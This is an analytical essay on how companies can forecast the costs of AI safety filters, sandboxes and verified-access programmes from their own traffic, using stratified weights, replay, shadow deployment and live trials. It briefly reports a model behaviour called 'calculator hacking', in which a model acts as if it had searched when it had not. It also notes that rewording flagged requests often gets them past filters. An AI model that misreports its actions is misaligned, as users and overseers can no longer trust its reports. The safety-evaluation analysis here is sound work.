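Wrong weights are the most common fault because benchmark writers rarely have a particular product in mind. The wrong unit matters mainly for agents. Faults can also combine, as in Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions, which has the wrong weights for a biologist and the wrong unit for an agent that works all day.

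A developer can find most of the features in the third column in its own logs, before it has tested the measure at all.

### Slowdowns, blocks and bills

If a sandbox makes every job take 5% longer, a company with a thousand busy machines can make up for the slowdown by renting about fifty more, and the average is all it needs to plan for that. But extra machines don't help with tasks that a network limit makes impossible. For those, the company needs an exception to the limit, a different tool or a person to do the work.

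The distinction isn't fixed, though. A fallback model turns a refusal into a somewhat worse answer, while a time limit can make a small slowdown cause a complete failure. If a company's system stops any test after 60 seconds, a 10% slowdown doesn't affect the result of a 20-second test but makes a 55-second test fail every time.

Who pays also varies. Anthropic spreads the cost of running its classifiers across all its customers, but it charges individual customers for some blocked requests. Under its rules for the Fable models, a customer pays for a request that the biology, distillation or AI development classifier blocks before any answer begins. The charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. A request that the cybersecurity classifier blocks at that point is free. If a block comes partway through an answer, the customer pays for the input and the text produced so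 far. The customer also pays separately for the substitute model's answer, less a credit for reprocessing the conversation. A block late in a long agent run probably costs the customer the most, because the input by then includes much of the run's history.

Anthropic adds that the categories where it charges for blocks are those with its lowest false positive rates. That won't reassure drug designers, because the biology classifier is supposed to catch drug design. Anthropic presumably doesn't count those blocks as false positives, and the designers still pay for them.

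The drawbacks of some safety measures change more often than those of others. A sandbox on a developer's own servers gets slower or faster mostly when the developer changes something. Trained refusals last as long as the model does. But a provider can retune a filter overnight, and customers may not all get the change at the same time. Anthropic's August biology update reached its own apps and API platform first, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds to follow, so the same model could temporarily have different fallback rates depending on where a customer had bought it.

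### When the average will do

An average is safe to use when a measure's overhead is nearly the same across applications. Of the applications that Ant moved into gVisor, 95% lost less than 3% of their performance. For that group, an average can't be wrong by more than three percentage points, whatever the mix of applications.

Sometimes a developer can decide without knowing the mix. If it can live with the cost in the worst stratum, it can adopt the measure and skip the weighting. A similar shortcut works for choosing between two measures, A and B, with costs aₖ and bₖ in stratum k. The difference between their average costs is

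Σ wₖ (aₖ − bₖ).

If safety measure A preserves at least as much task performance as B in every stratum, it does so for every product, and any benchmark that covers all the strata will rank the two correctly. Relying on the average fails when the ranking changes between strata, as it did when FIDES beat an ordinary agent on average but not on travel tasks.

The average also works when the benchmark resembles the product's traffic. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* compares the latest Fable model with its Mythos twin. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests agents on scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 75.3%. A team doing similar work can reasonably expect the filters to lower performance by about 0.7 points, which is too little to notice.

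A virology laboratory shouldn't make the same inference just because it also does science. Anthropic still advises against using Fable models for professional biology research. For two cybersecurity tests and one protein design test, the comparison page gives a score for Mythos 5.2 but not for Fable 5.2. Readers can therefore see how much the filters reduce performance where the effect is small, but not where it is probably large.

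Finally, an average is good enough for some decisions that concern all users. A provider budgeting computing for its classifiers needs the average escalation rate over all its traffic. A regulator comparing two filters for general use may want to know which one wrongly blocks fewer requests in total. An average can answer that if its weights come from national use rather than a benchmark. The regulator must also be willing to treat a thousand people who each have one request wrongly blocked as equal to one person who has a thousand blocked. That seems fine for a chat assistant, but it is harder to accept if the one person is a doctor who can no longer use the product.

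### The case for a common figure

Anyone can check a public average. Two companies that run the same questions with the same weights get comparable results, and neither can easily change the method in its own favor. But a developer that forecasts a safety measure's drawbacks from private data chooses how to divide its traffic, which period to study and how much loss to accept. A product manager who already dislikes a filter can usually find some slice of traffic where it looks intolerable. If a developer examines 20 independent slices, and each has a 5% chance of showing an unacceptable loss by chance alone, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

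This is a good reason not to let developers make up both the performance losses and the weights used to average them. Testers can publish the loss in each stratum, and the developer then supplies only its mix weights, which an auditor can compare with the logs. The resulting forecast can't fall outside the range of the published losses. If the developer also has to write down its strata and the largest loss it will accept before it sees any results, it has little room to make excuses afterwards. If it believes that its users' health questions differ from the benchmark's, it should have to show the measurements.

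Averages are also easier to game than they look. A company can choose whether to count sessions or requests, and whether to score a fallback as a success or a failure. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the choice of how to score fallbacks moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. Regulators and buyers still need one common figure for comparing products, so the remedy is to publish the breakdown next to it.

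Small strata raise a different problem, because an estimate from a handful of requests may be worse than an average that describes somebody else's traffic. Suppose the true cost in a stratum is c, a developer measures it on n independent requests, and the benchmark average is C. The typical errors are

local estimate: √(c(1 − c) ÷ n)

benchmark average: |c − C|.

A block rate estimated from 15 requests is typically off by about 8 points when the true rate is 10%, so a benchmark average of 5% or 15% would be closer. But in one small probe, Fable 5's launch filters blocked all 15 high-school biology questions. The probe's overall average of 36% was off by roughly 60 points for that subject, and even that tiny sample gave a much better estimate. The developer doesn't know the true rate in advance, so can't apply this comparison as a mechanical rule, but splitting traffic into categories is worthwhile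 only where their block rates differ by more than the sampling error. When a category is too small to measure alone, the developer can also use results from similar ones, such as microbiology for virology, before falling back on the overall average.

### Benefit needs the same breakdown

Safety measures often make a model less useful for legitimate work in the same fields where misuse is dangerous. A filter that never interrupted anyone who works with viruses or software exploits would probably not stop much misuse of them. A large loss of usefulness in one field therefore does not prove that a measure is bad.

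Biology is the clearest case. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. It also cites the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report gives some idea of how often worrying requests occur. According to the broadcaster KEYT, Anthropic identified about 35 separate research efforts with potentially concerning activity in 30 days, though the company couldn't be certain whether the people involved intended harm.

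To judge a measure, a developer needs the benefit in each stratum as well as the cost. Let bₖ be the harm that the measure prevents per request in stratum k, in the same unit as the cost cₖ. The net value per request is

V(w) = Σ wₖ (bₖ − cₖ).

Suppose a filter costs users one cent per ordinary request and 50 cents per biology request, and prevents $2 of expected harm per biology request and none elsewhere. In 1,000 requests, 10 of them about biology, the filter costs $14.90 and prevents $20 of harm, for a net gain of $5.10. If the developer switches the filter off for everything except biology, the cost falls to $5 and the net gain rises to $15. A developer who saw only the costs by stratum might instead have switched it off for biology, where the cost per request is by far the highest, and left it on for everything else.

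Real measures also protect some subgroups better than others. Gemma-3's refusal training had a greater downside in Vietnamese than in English but made the model no safer, which is evidence of a flaw. Another model's low refusal rate in Somali probably meant weak protection. The classifier that Anthropic added in July 2026 seems to have made debugging harder in return for a security gain that the company called modest.

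The weakness of this method is that nobody can count the attacks that didn't happen, whereas a developer can quickly count refused requests. For a biological weapon, bₖ is a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous loss. Careful people will disagree about its value by a factor of a hundred or more, but leaving it out amounts to setting it to zero.

Developers also have a reason to leave a filter out because much of the harm from misuse falls on other people. If someone uses a company's product to break into a hospital, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the damage. The company can correctly calculate that a filter loses it money and still be wrong to remove it. Providers may instead filter too broadly, because they get the blame for a famous case of misuse while their customers bear most of the loss from wrong blocks. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*,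 describe safeguards as "reputational insurance" for companies that host biological AI tools.

A developer's forecast of its own losses from a safety measure is therefore good evidence for choosing a product, moving a filter or asking the provider for an exemption, but it can't by itself justify switching the measure off when the likely victims are outsiders.

### Costly measures for the riskiest tasks

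Since danger is concentrated, a developer can keep its most expensive protection for a few tasks. If the protected tasks make up a share q of the total and each costs m times as much as usual, and tasks otherwise cost the same, the added cost is

q (m − 1).

Suppose that having several independent models and a human reviewer check a task makes it 40 times as expensive. No company could afford this for all its work. If one task in 1,000 is dangerous and only those tasks get the checks, total spending rises by 3.9%. The common argument that a company with expensive safety measures will lose its customers to a cheaper competitor assumes that the company applies those measures to every task.

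The weak point is the sorting. Suppose the sorter recognises 90% of the dangerous tasks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, which would be a respectable result. Harmless tasks are so much more common that they would make up 92% of the tasks given extra protection, and total spending would rise by 42% instead of 3.9%. One dangerous task in ten would get no extra protection, however good the reviewers are. Attackers will also try to make their tasks look routine, so the sorter's 90% recognition rate may fall.

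The 3.9% figure is itself an average. A company that only maintains power-grid software might find that the sorter picks out nearly all of its tasks, and pay close to the full 40 times. That expense may be justified, given the harm a mistake could do, but the company can't plan its budget from the provider's figure.

Developers can make the sorting easier by requiring dangerous operations to pass through a few known points, much as banks let only certain employees release large payments. In OpenAI's Codex, the edge of the sandbox is such a point. Software can check where an action goes more reliably than it can infer its purpose. But the boundary can still be in the wrong place. An agent could write a harmful change inside the project folder, where no reviewer looks, and it would do damage later, when somebody ran the code.

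A related approach restricts what users receive. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access to a model, because a malicious user can then steer it. The company's product Claude Security uses Mythos 5 to scan a customer's code and returns a list of flaws, each with a severity rating and a suggested fix. The customer never prompts the model. This removes most of the need to judge individual requests, but it helps only with tasks that somebody has built a product for. A defender who wants to know whether a flaw is exploitable on an unusual system can't ask. A list of flaws would also be useful to an attacker who scanned a copy of someone else's program, so the company still has to know something about its customers.

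### Access for verified professionals

It is often hard to tell from a request's wording whether it is dangerous. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone who wants to fix the code or someone who wants to break into it. In a later OpenAI demonstration, GPT-5.5 declined to write an exploit for a known vulnerability and offered a tool for detecting affected versions instead. With trusted access, it wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on.

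The argument for treating the two users differently is statistical. Suppose a filter blocks every request for an exploit. If one in 100 such requests from the general public is malicious, the filter blocks 99 legitimate requests for each malicious one. If only one in 10,000 from verified security staff is malicious, it blocks 9,999. For each attack it prevents, the same filter on the same requests does about 100 times as much damage to legitimate work among security staff. Grouping requests by who sends them can therefore be more useful than grouping them by their text.

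But the one-in-10,000 figure can change, because a verified account is worth more to an attacker than an ordinary one, which gives attackers a reason to apply for one or steal one. The September report from Anthropic (2026) describes a politically motivated hacker who used stolen API keys in a campaign against several victims. Providers have responded with stricter account security. OpenAI tells approved individuals in its programme, now called Daybreak Access, to check their hardware security keys and identity verification.

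Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* shows how much work the sorting takes. It has three tiers:

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations, up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
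| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users | None |

Individuals have to show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation or similar proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about its services and a recent report or client reference. These checks are sensible, but they will still exclude some people who should have access. Even a highly skilled independent penetration tester can apply only for Defense Access, which doesn't cover penetration testing.

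The programme also has drawbacks that a false positive rate doesn't measure. Most members have to let Anthropic retain their data, a condition that led the ARC Prize Foundation to decline to test Fable 5. Developers can't yet use the programme for a product whose customers prompt the model themselves. In Anthropic's developer console, an organisation that exceeds its user limit in one of the upper two tiers loses access in every workspace until it is back under the limit. Approved users may still have permitted work blocked, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that violates its policies. These are drawbacks of the filter, since nobody would need to apply to the programme without it.

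The case for checking people instead of requests is even stronger in biology, because software can't reliably predict from a new protein's sequence whether it is dangerous. Feldman and colleagues propose that universities, companies and other research institutions vouch for their own scientists, while the tool's host screens the designs and watches for use that doesn't fit the stated purpose. A reviewer would let an influenza vaccine researcher continue after producing a design that resembles a viral protein, but would investigate more closely if the same design came from someone who said they were studying mitochondrial genomes.

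Feldman and colleagues expect little friction, since scientists already need approval for grants and laboratory work. They also see little reason for unaffiliated people to use the most capable tools alone, though an institution could sponsor them. That seems right for software that designs whole genomes, but it is less convincing for general language models, which biologists also use for ordinary work. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a subscriber of about three years complains of blocks on bioinformatics, teaching and laboratory planning. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges "high friction" for some researchers, but it is open only to select institutions that have service agreements with the company. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative,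 advises developers to match restrictions to each tool's risk and asks platforms to keep access equitable.

Institutions can misjudge people too, and they see little of what a scientist does with a tool after approval, as Feldman and colleagues admit. The provider sees more but may not be able to interpret what it sees. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, scientists in the cases behind Anthropic's September report had evaded regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research. Anthropic banned accounts but did not name the institutions, partly because it was unsure what the scientists were trying to do.

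Feldman and colleagues also want providers to share lists of the people and institutions whose access they have revoked, so that a banned user can't switch to a competitor. This would make correct bans far more effective, but a scientist banned by mistake would lose access to other providers too. If one researcher's actions cost an institution its trusted status, all of its researchers could lose their tools.

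## Forecasting the cost from one's own traffic

A developer that keeps logs can forecast what a safety measure will cost before switching it on. Suppose that a company's assistant gets a million legitimate requests a month, and the company wants to know how many of them a new filter would wrongly block. It divides the requests into four strata and measures the filter's false positive rate in each:

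| Stratum | Share of requests | Requests a month | Wrongly blocked | Wrong blocks a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 70% | 700,000 | 0.02% | 140 |
| Security debugging | 5% | 50,000 | 4% | 2,000 |
| Health | 10% | 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 |
| Other | 15% | 150,000 | 0.01% | 15 |
| **All** | 100% | 1,000,000 | **0.32%** | **3,155** |

Security debugging makes up 5% of the requests but 63% of the wrong blocks. A benchmark that weighted the four subjects equally would give a rate of 1.26%, or about 12,600 blocks, which is four times the actual number. If the company relied on a provider's average of 0.05%, it would expect 500 blocks and get six times as many.

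*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) defends weighting difficulty levels equally when nobody knows the mix a system will face, because equal weights favour no level over another. That is reasonable for benchmark writers, but this company can look up the mix in its own traffic.

### The unit and the strata

The company first decides what to count. For a chat assistant this is usually the request, and for an agent it is the run. OpenAI paused internal use of a long-running model after a series of incidents, and concluded that a useful evaluation should match real use in the mix of tasks and the length of runs.

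The strata should be based on what determines the cost, such as the subject of a request for a filter or the type of operation for a sandbox. Grouping by price plan or department is convenient, but it usually mixes requests that a filter rarely blocks with ones it often blocks.

A language model will have to sort the million requests, and it will mislabel some. Suppose it labels 2% of the coding requests as security debugging. The security stratum then appears to contain 64,000 requests instead of 50,000. If the company measures the block rate on requests sorted by the same model, the total is still right, because the misplaced coding requests lower the measured rate for security. But if the company multiplies 64,000 by a 4% rate from a correctly labelled benchmark, it will forecast about 3,700 blocks in total instead of 3,155.

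Very narrow strata need more data than most companies have. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, only 0.6% of requests concern the database language SQL. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, estimate that a stable SQL ranking would take 3,000 to 5,000 SQL votes, and so about a million votes overall. They instead trained a language model on up to 1.5 million votes to predict how models would rank on any single prompt. Combining these predictions over a company's past prompts gives that company its own ranking.

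The site's overall ranking predicted individual votes somewhat better than treating every outcome as equally likely. The prompt-specific model improved on the overall ranking by several times that margin. A company could train a similar model to predict which requests a filter will block, although it would need many examples of blocked requests.

Overall rankings also depend heavily on the mix of prompts. In *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), adding at most 10,000 Hungarian prompts moved one model from 33rd place to 18th.

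### Replay and shadow deployment

To find the rate in each stratum, the company can replay a sample of stored requests through the measure. Replay is quick, and the company can repeat it with other settings. The company can also use a shadow deployment, running the measure on live traffic and recording its decisions without acting on them. Anthropic did this for a month with the classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues describe. A shadow deployment takes longer, but it tests the measure on complete, current requests, including files and search results that the logs may leave out.

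Neither method shows how people would react to a block. In a shadow deployment, a conversation continues past the point where a real block would have interrupted it, and the same text may trigger the filter again, so the first flag in a conversation is more reliable than later ones.

A filter on users' requests is the easiest measure to replay, because it needs only the stored text. To test new refusal training, the company needs fresh answers from the new model. It might try to save money by estimating the new model's performance from the old model's logs, but *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) warns that such estimates fail when the logs contain few answers like those the new model would give.

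If the filter belongs to the provider, the company has to send the sample through the provider's service and pay for it. Thousands of security requests in one afternoon could also resemble an attack. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to its most cyber-capable models when suspicious activity passes a threshold. If the customer hasn't given each of its users a separate identifier, the whole organisation may lose access. It would be sensible to ask the provider before a large replay.

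### Refusal codes

Most providers attach a code to a blocked request, and the company can log that code. The codes below come from the OpenAI page, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, Google's *Safety settings* and the reference for OpenAI's Chat Completions service.

| Service | Code for a block | Further detail |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | Stop reason `refusal` | A category: `cyber`, `bio`, `frontier_llm`, `reasoning_extraction`, `general_harms` or none |
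| OpenAI's cybersecurity checks | Error code `cyber_policy` | Can arrive partway through an answer |
| OpenAI's Chat Completions | Finish reason `content_filter` | The filter has removed some content |
| Google's Gemini API | An error with the code `safety`, `jailbreak`, `prohibited_content` or `blocklist` | The last three concern the user's input |

Anthropic's API returns refusals as successful responses, so monitoring that tracks only errors will miss them. Anthropic advises developers to log each refusal and each answer from a fallback model separately. The difference between the two counts indicates how many refused requests no fallback model answered.

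Counting refusals can understate how often users get the weaker model. For about an hour after a fallback, Anthropic's service can send the rest of the conversation straight to the fallback model. A conversation with one refusal and nine more turns would then contain ten answers from the weaker model. Counting refusals can also overstate the frequency, because an agent and its subagents can produce several refusals in a single turn.

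Refusals that come from training may have no code. *The refusal in the API is always null*, a developer's 2024 post on OpenAI's forum, shows a response in which GPT-4o mini apologised and declined to help, yet the finish reason was normal and the refusal field was empty. The company has to examine the text of the answers to find such cases, but a search for set phrases can badly overcount refusals, as it did in the study of student network defenders.

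### Judging the flags

A flag is a problem for the company only if the request was legitimate, so specialists in the subject should judge the flagged requests. The company should mix in some unflagged requests so that the specialists don't assume every item is suspicious. It should also write down what counts as legitimate, since a provider may think it is correct to block a drug design question that the company considers legitimate.

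Suppose the filter flags 300 of 6,000 security requests, 240 of them wrongly. If reviewers misjudge a tenth of the wrong flags and a tenth of the correct ones, they will report 222 wrong flags, and the measured rate of wrongly flagged requests will be 3.7% instead of 4%.

This work takes little time because reviewers can skip nearly all the requests that the filter allowed. A sample of 20,000 requests, drawn equally from coding, security and health with a few from the last stratum, would contain about 300 wrong blocks. At five minutes each, reviewers could judge those in 25 hours.

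It takes far more work to find answers that have become thinner without a refusal, because somebody has to grade every answer. A language model can do most of the grading, but its scores may be biased. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, correct for this with a small random sample that people also grade. Within each stratum, the estimate is

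Y − β (S₁ − S₂)

where Y is the average human grade in the sample, S₁ is the model's average score on the same answers and S₂ is its average score on all answers. If the model is always too generous by the same amount, the error appears in both S₁ and S₂ and cancels. The researchers choose the number β to reduce the random error as much as possible.

The correction makes each human grade worth about

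1 ÷ (1 − (1 − π)R²)

ordinary ones, where π is the share of answers that people graded and R² is the share of the variation in human grades that the model's scores explain. If people grade 10% of the answers and R² is 60%, each grade counts for 2.2. In tests on eight public benchmarks, the gain ranged from 2.7 to 11. Those benchmarks have clear right answers, so the gain would probably be smaller for a question like whether medical advice left out something important.

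### The forecast and its margin of error

The company multiplies each stratum's rate by its share of the traffic and adds the results, as in the formula for the average cost. With its figures, 0.7 × 0.02% + 0.05 × 4% + 0.1 × 1% + 0.15 × 0.01% comes to 0.3155%, which the table rounds to 0.32%.

If pₖ is the measured rate in stratum k and nₖ the number of requests sampled there, the standard error of the forecast is

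√(Σ wₖ² pₖ(1 − pₖ) ÷ nₖ).

For a sample of fixed size, the error is smallest when the company divides the sample in proportion to wₖ√(pₖ(1 − pₖ)):

| Stratum | wₖ√(pₖ(1 − pₖ)) | Best share of the sample | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.0099 | 32% | 70% |
| Security debugging | 0.0098 | 31% | 5% |
| Health | 0.0099 | 32% | 10% |
| Other | 0.0015 | 5% | 15% |

Security gets 31% of the sample although it makes up 5% of the traffic, because its block rate is high and uncertain. The company doesn't know the rates in advance, so it would start with a few hundred requests from each stratum and use those results to divide the rest of the sample.

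Suppose it samples 6,000 requests from each of the first three strata and 2,000 from the last. The standard error is then 0.022 percentage points, and a 95% interval runs from about 0.27% to 0.36%, or roughly 2,700 to 3,600 blocks a month. If it divided the same 20,000 requests among the strata in proportion to traffic, the standard error would be 0.039 points, and it would need three times as many requests to match this precision.

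The formula fails when a sample contains no wrong blocks. If the true rate for coding is 0.02%, there is a 30% chance that none of the 6,000 coding requests is wrongly blocked. The formula would then imply that the rate is exactly zero, with no uncertainty. A better estimate comes from the rule of three, which says that if n independent requests produce no wrong block, the true rate is probably below 3/n. At a rate of 3/n, the chance of seeing none is about 5%. For 6,000 requests the limit is 0.05%, which still allows 350 wrong blocks a month in coding. If the filter takes little compute, the company can avoid the problem by replaying all 700,000 coding requests through it and judging only the ones the filter flags.

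Requests from the same person also tend to resemble each other, so they contain less information than independent ones. A common correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of requests per user and ρ measures how alike a user's requests are. Suppose 1,000 people send the 50,000 security requests, 50 each, and ρ is 0.1. If the company takes six requests from each person, its 6,000 requests contain as much information as 4,000 independent ones. If it takes all 50 requests from 120 people, they contain as much as about 1,000.

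Yu and colleagues observe that safety benchmarks typically report a single figure without such an interval. Even a careful interval covers only sampling error, so it can't show whether the rates will apply to next month's traffic or to another company's.

### Carrying a rate over to other requests

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they apply a trial's results to people who weren't in it. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, imagine a trial in Los Angeles that measures a treatment's effect at each age. The population of New York City is older. If the effect at a given age is the same in both cities, then

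effect in New York = Σ (effect at each age in Los Angeles × share of New Yorkers of that age).

The company does the same calculation with its strata. Demographers have used this method for over a century. Pearl and Bareinboim explain that it is valid only if nothing else that differs between the cities changes the effect at a given age.

They then replace age with language proficiency, which is related to age but doesn't influence the effect. If the two cities have the same mix of ages but New Yorkers learn the language younger, the effect is the same in both cities, and reweighting by proficiency would make a correct figure wrong.

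A label such as "security debugging" may be more like language proficiency than age. Suppose the filter mainly reacts to exploit code, blocking 16% of security requests that contain it and 1% of those that don't. If a fifth of the requests in a benchmark's security section contain exploit code, the section's average block rate is 4%. If half of the company's security requests contain it, the company's block rate for those requests is 8.5%, and the total forecast rises from 3,155 blocks to 5,405.

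Often the company won't know what share of its requests have the feature that matters. *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* (Nguyen, Ackerman and colleagues, 2018) addresses this problem for medical trials. The simplest approach is to repeat the calculation for each plausible share. If between 10% and 50% of the security requests contain exploit code, the forecast ranges from about 2,400 to 5,400 blocks, a much wider range than the sampling interval.

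Reweighting can't help with types of requests that the benchmark left out. If some of the company's users ask health questions in Somali and the benchmark is entirely in English, no set of weights will produce a rate for those questions. *Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research*, a framework for medical studies, recommends checking for overlap between the study population and the target population before estimating anything.

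The company should also avoid strata that the measure changes, such as conversation length. A filter can shorten conversations by driving users away or lengthen them by making users try again, so the lengths in last month's logs are the wrong weights for a month with the filter on. Pearl and Bareinboim show that the ordinary formula fails for such variables.

### OpenAI's forecasts from old conversations

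The closest published precedent concerns model misbehaviour rather than wrong blocks. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took random conversations with an existing ChatGPT model, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next answer. Another model then graded the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, the researchers graded its real traffic in the same way. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

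Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When a rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. In the categories where it could be compared with OpenAI's usual test of deliberately difficult prompts, the method was right 92% of the time and the usual test 54%.

For GPT-5.4, however, the method was only about as accurate overall as assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially. A company that already has a similar filter should therefore compare any elaborate forecast with last month's figures.

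The worst error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and found 35.2. The prediction was too low mostly because their test setup differed from the real product. With an identical setup, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. The company therefore needs to replay requests with the same instructions, tools and settings that its customers use.

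An identical setup is hardest to arrange for agents, because their actions depend on files and services that have since changed. For agents working on OpenAI's own code, the researchers had a language model simulate the tools' responses, using the original conversation, a copy of the code from the time and a database of past responses. Another model then compared real and simulated runs. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but only 11.6% of the time when the simulating model did not have these aids.

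### Private logs

Many companies can't store what their users write, or can't let staff read it. They can still run a shadow deployment that records only each request's stratum and the filter's decision. This produces reliable mix weights and flag rates, but without the text nobody can check which flags were wrong. To check them, the company needs some users who agree to let reviewers read their requests.

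Those users may differ from the rest. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. Suppose half of the invented company's health requests come from people who opt out. In the remaining logs, health falls from 10% of requests to about 5%, and the forecast falls from 0.32% to 0.28%. The company can correct this by taking the weights from counts of all traffic and only the block rates from the readable logs. But if people with the most sensitive health questions are the most likely to opt out, the measured block rate for health will still be wrong.

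### Before launch

A company that hasn't launched its product has no logs, but it can borrow requests from a public collection such as WildChat and estimate its mix of requests from its business plan, a trial with early customers or a similar product. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes that benchmark makers publish scores weighted for a few typical uses, along with results for the worst tenth of subjects. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) predicts a model's score on new programming tasks without using strata, by giving more weight to existing test prompts that resemble those tasks.

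OpenAI has tested how well public conversations can substitute for private ones. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations with five OpenAI models. For three recent models, the predicted rates of misbehaviour were off by a factor of about three or less on average. Williams and colleagues report a version of the comparison in which the average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent private data.

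A 2.44-fold error in either direction would put the company's 3,155 blocks between about 1,300 and 7,700. That range is precise enough to decide whether the filter needs a closer look, but not to set a staffing budget. Wrong blocks may be easier or harder to predict than misbehaviour.

WildChat is a poor substitute for agent traffic. Its conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages. Errors were about 37 times as large for the kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents' work.

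The company should therefore calculate the forecast for several possible traffic mixes before launch. Each percentage point of its traffic that moves from coding to security adds about 400 wrong blocks a month, so the share of security work is the figure most worth investigating.

### How forecasts fail

**Users rephrase blocked requests.** Anthropic tells users of its Fable models that editing a flagged message before trying again often helps. OpenAI suggests describing the defensive purpose of security work and leaving out unnecessary details of the exploit. Suppose users reword each of the 2,000 wrongly blocked security requests once, and half of the new attempts succeed. The number of blocks rises to 3,000, but only 1,000 requests remain unanswered. A forecast that ignores rephrasing would therefore predict too few blocks and too many lost answers.

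If users move half of the security work to a competitor, the company will wrongly block 2,155 of the remaining 975,000 requests. Its average wrong-block rate will fall from 0.32% to 0.22%, which looks like an improvement although the filter is the same and the company has lost customers. The company should track the number of requests in each stratum as well as the block rate.

**The traffic mix changes over time.** If security grows from 5% to 10% of requests and coding falls by five percentage points, the forecast rises to 5,145 blocks. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour typically varied more during a single model's deployment than between one model and the next, although changes to the models' instructions may explain part of this. They suggest using the most recent traffic, so the company should update its weights regularly.

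Providers can retune their filters without releasing a new model, as Anthropic did with its biology filter in August. A customer that checked only for new model versions would have missed that change. Customers can catch such changes by replaying the same few hundred requests every week. Because the requests stay the same, even a small change in the number blocked is easy to notice.

**Measures interact.** Suppose the company's first filter wrongly blocks 4% of security requests, and it adds a second that wrongly blocks 3%. Together they could block anything from 4%, if the second catches only requests that the first already blocks, to 7%, if they never overlap, so the company has to test them together. A fallback model may have its own filters, and it may run out of capacity. Anthropic warns that if the fallback model reaches its rate limit, the customer gets the original refusal. Reaching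 the limit is most likely during a security emergency, when many engineers send similar requests at once.

**Counting wrong blocks request by request leaves out some failures.** If OpenAI suspends a customer's access to a model after repeated flags, the customer's harmless coding requests to that model fail too. The forecast of 140 wrong blocks in coding doesn't include this risk.

### A live trial

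Since a replay can't show how users react, the company should finish with a small live trial. It might switch the filter on for 5% of its users, chosen at random, for a month. Choosing users instead of individual requests lets the company see whether people rephrase, give up or leave.

The trial would cover about 50,000 requests. The company's own forecast implies 158 wrong blocks, compared with 25 from the provider's average and 629 from the equal-weight benchmark. Allowing for the similarity of security requests from the same person, a result between about 110 and 205 would be consistent with the company's forecast. The trial is therefore easily large enough to distinguish between the three forecasts, but it is too small to measure the rate of wrong blocks for coding, where only seven are expected.

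If the result is far outside the expected range, the company should look for the stratum responsible before it changes the total. Brendan Gregg did much the same when the Meltdown patches slowed one application far more than expected.

### Making the decision

The person who approves the filter needs to see the total, the worst-hit stratum and the expected benefit together. Suppose a wrong block costs an average of $5 in lost time and goodwill, and the company believes the filter prevents one incident every 50 months that would cost $1 million, including harm to outsiders. The company also believes nearly all of this benefit comes from security requests.

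| What to show | Forecast for a month |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 3,155 wrong blocks (2,700 to 3,600), or about $15,800 |
| Worst-hit stratum | Security debugging: 4% blocked, 2,000 wrong blocks, $10,000 |
| Expected benefit | $20,000, nearly all from security |

A workable rule is to adopt the filter if its expected benefit exceeds the cost at the upper end of the interval and no stratum loses more than a preset share of its requests. At 3,600 blocks the cost is $18,000, so the filter passes the first test. If the limit is 2%, the filter fails the second test, because security engineers would lose 4% of their requests.

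The company shouldn't exempt security, since that would remove nearly all the benefit. If the provider allows it, the company could exempt health questions and save $5,000 a month with little loss of protection. For the security engineers, it could set up a fallback model or apply for verified access, then measure the rate again.

The benefit is the least certain figure in the table. The current filter pays for itself only if it prevents a $1 million incident at least once every 63 months, which is close to the company's estimate of once every 50 months. Exempting health moves the break-even point to about 93 months, so the filter would still be worth keeping if the true interval were nearly twice the company's estimate.
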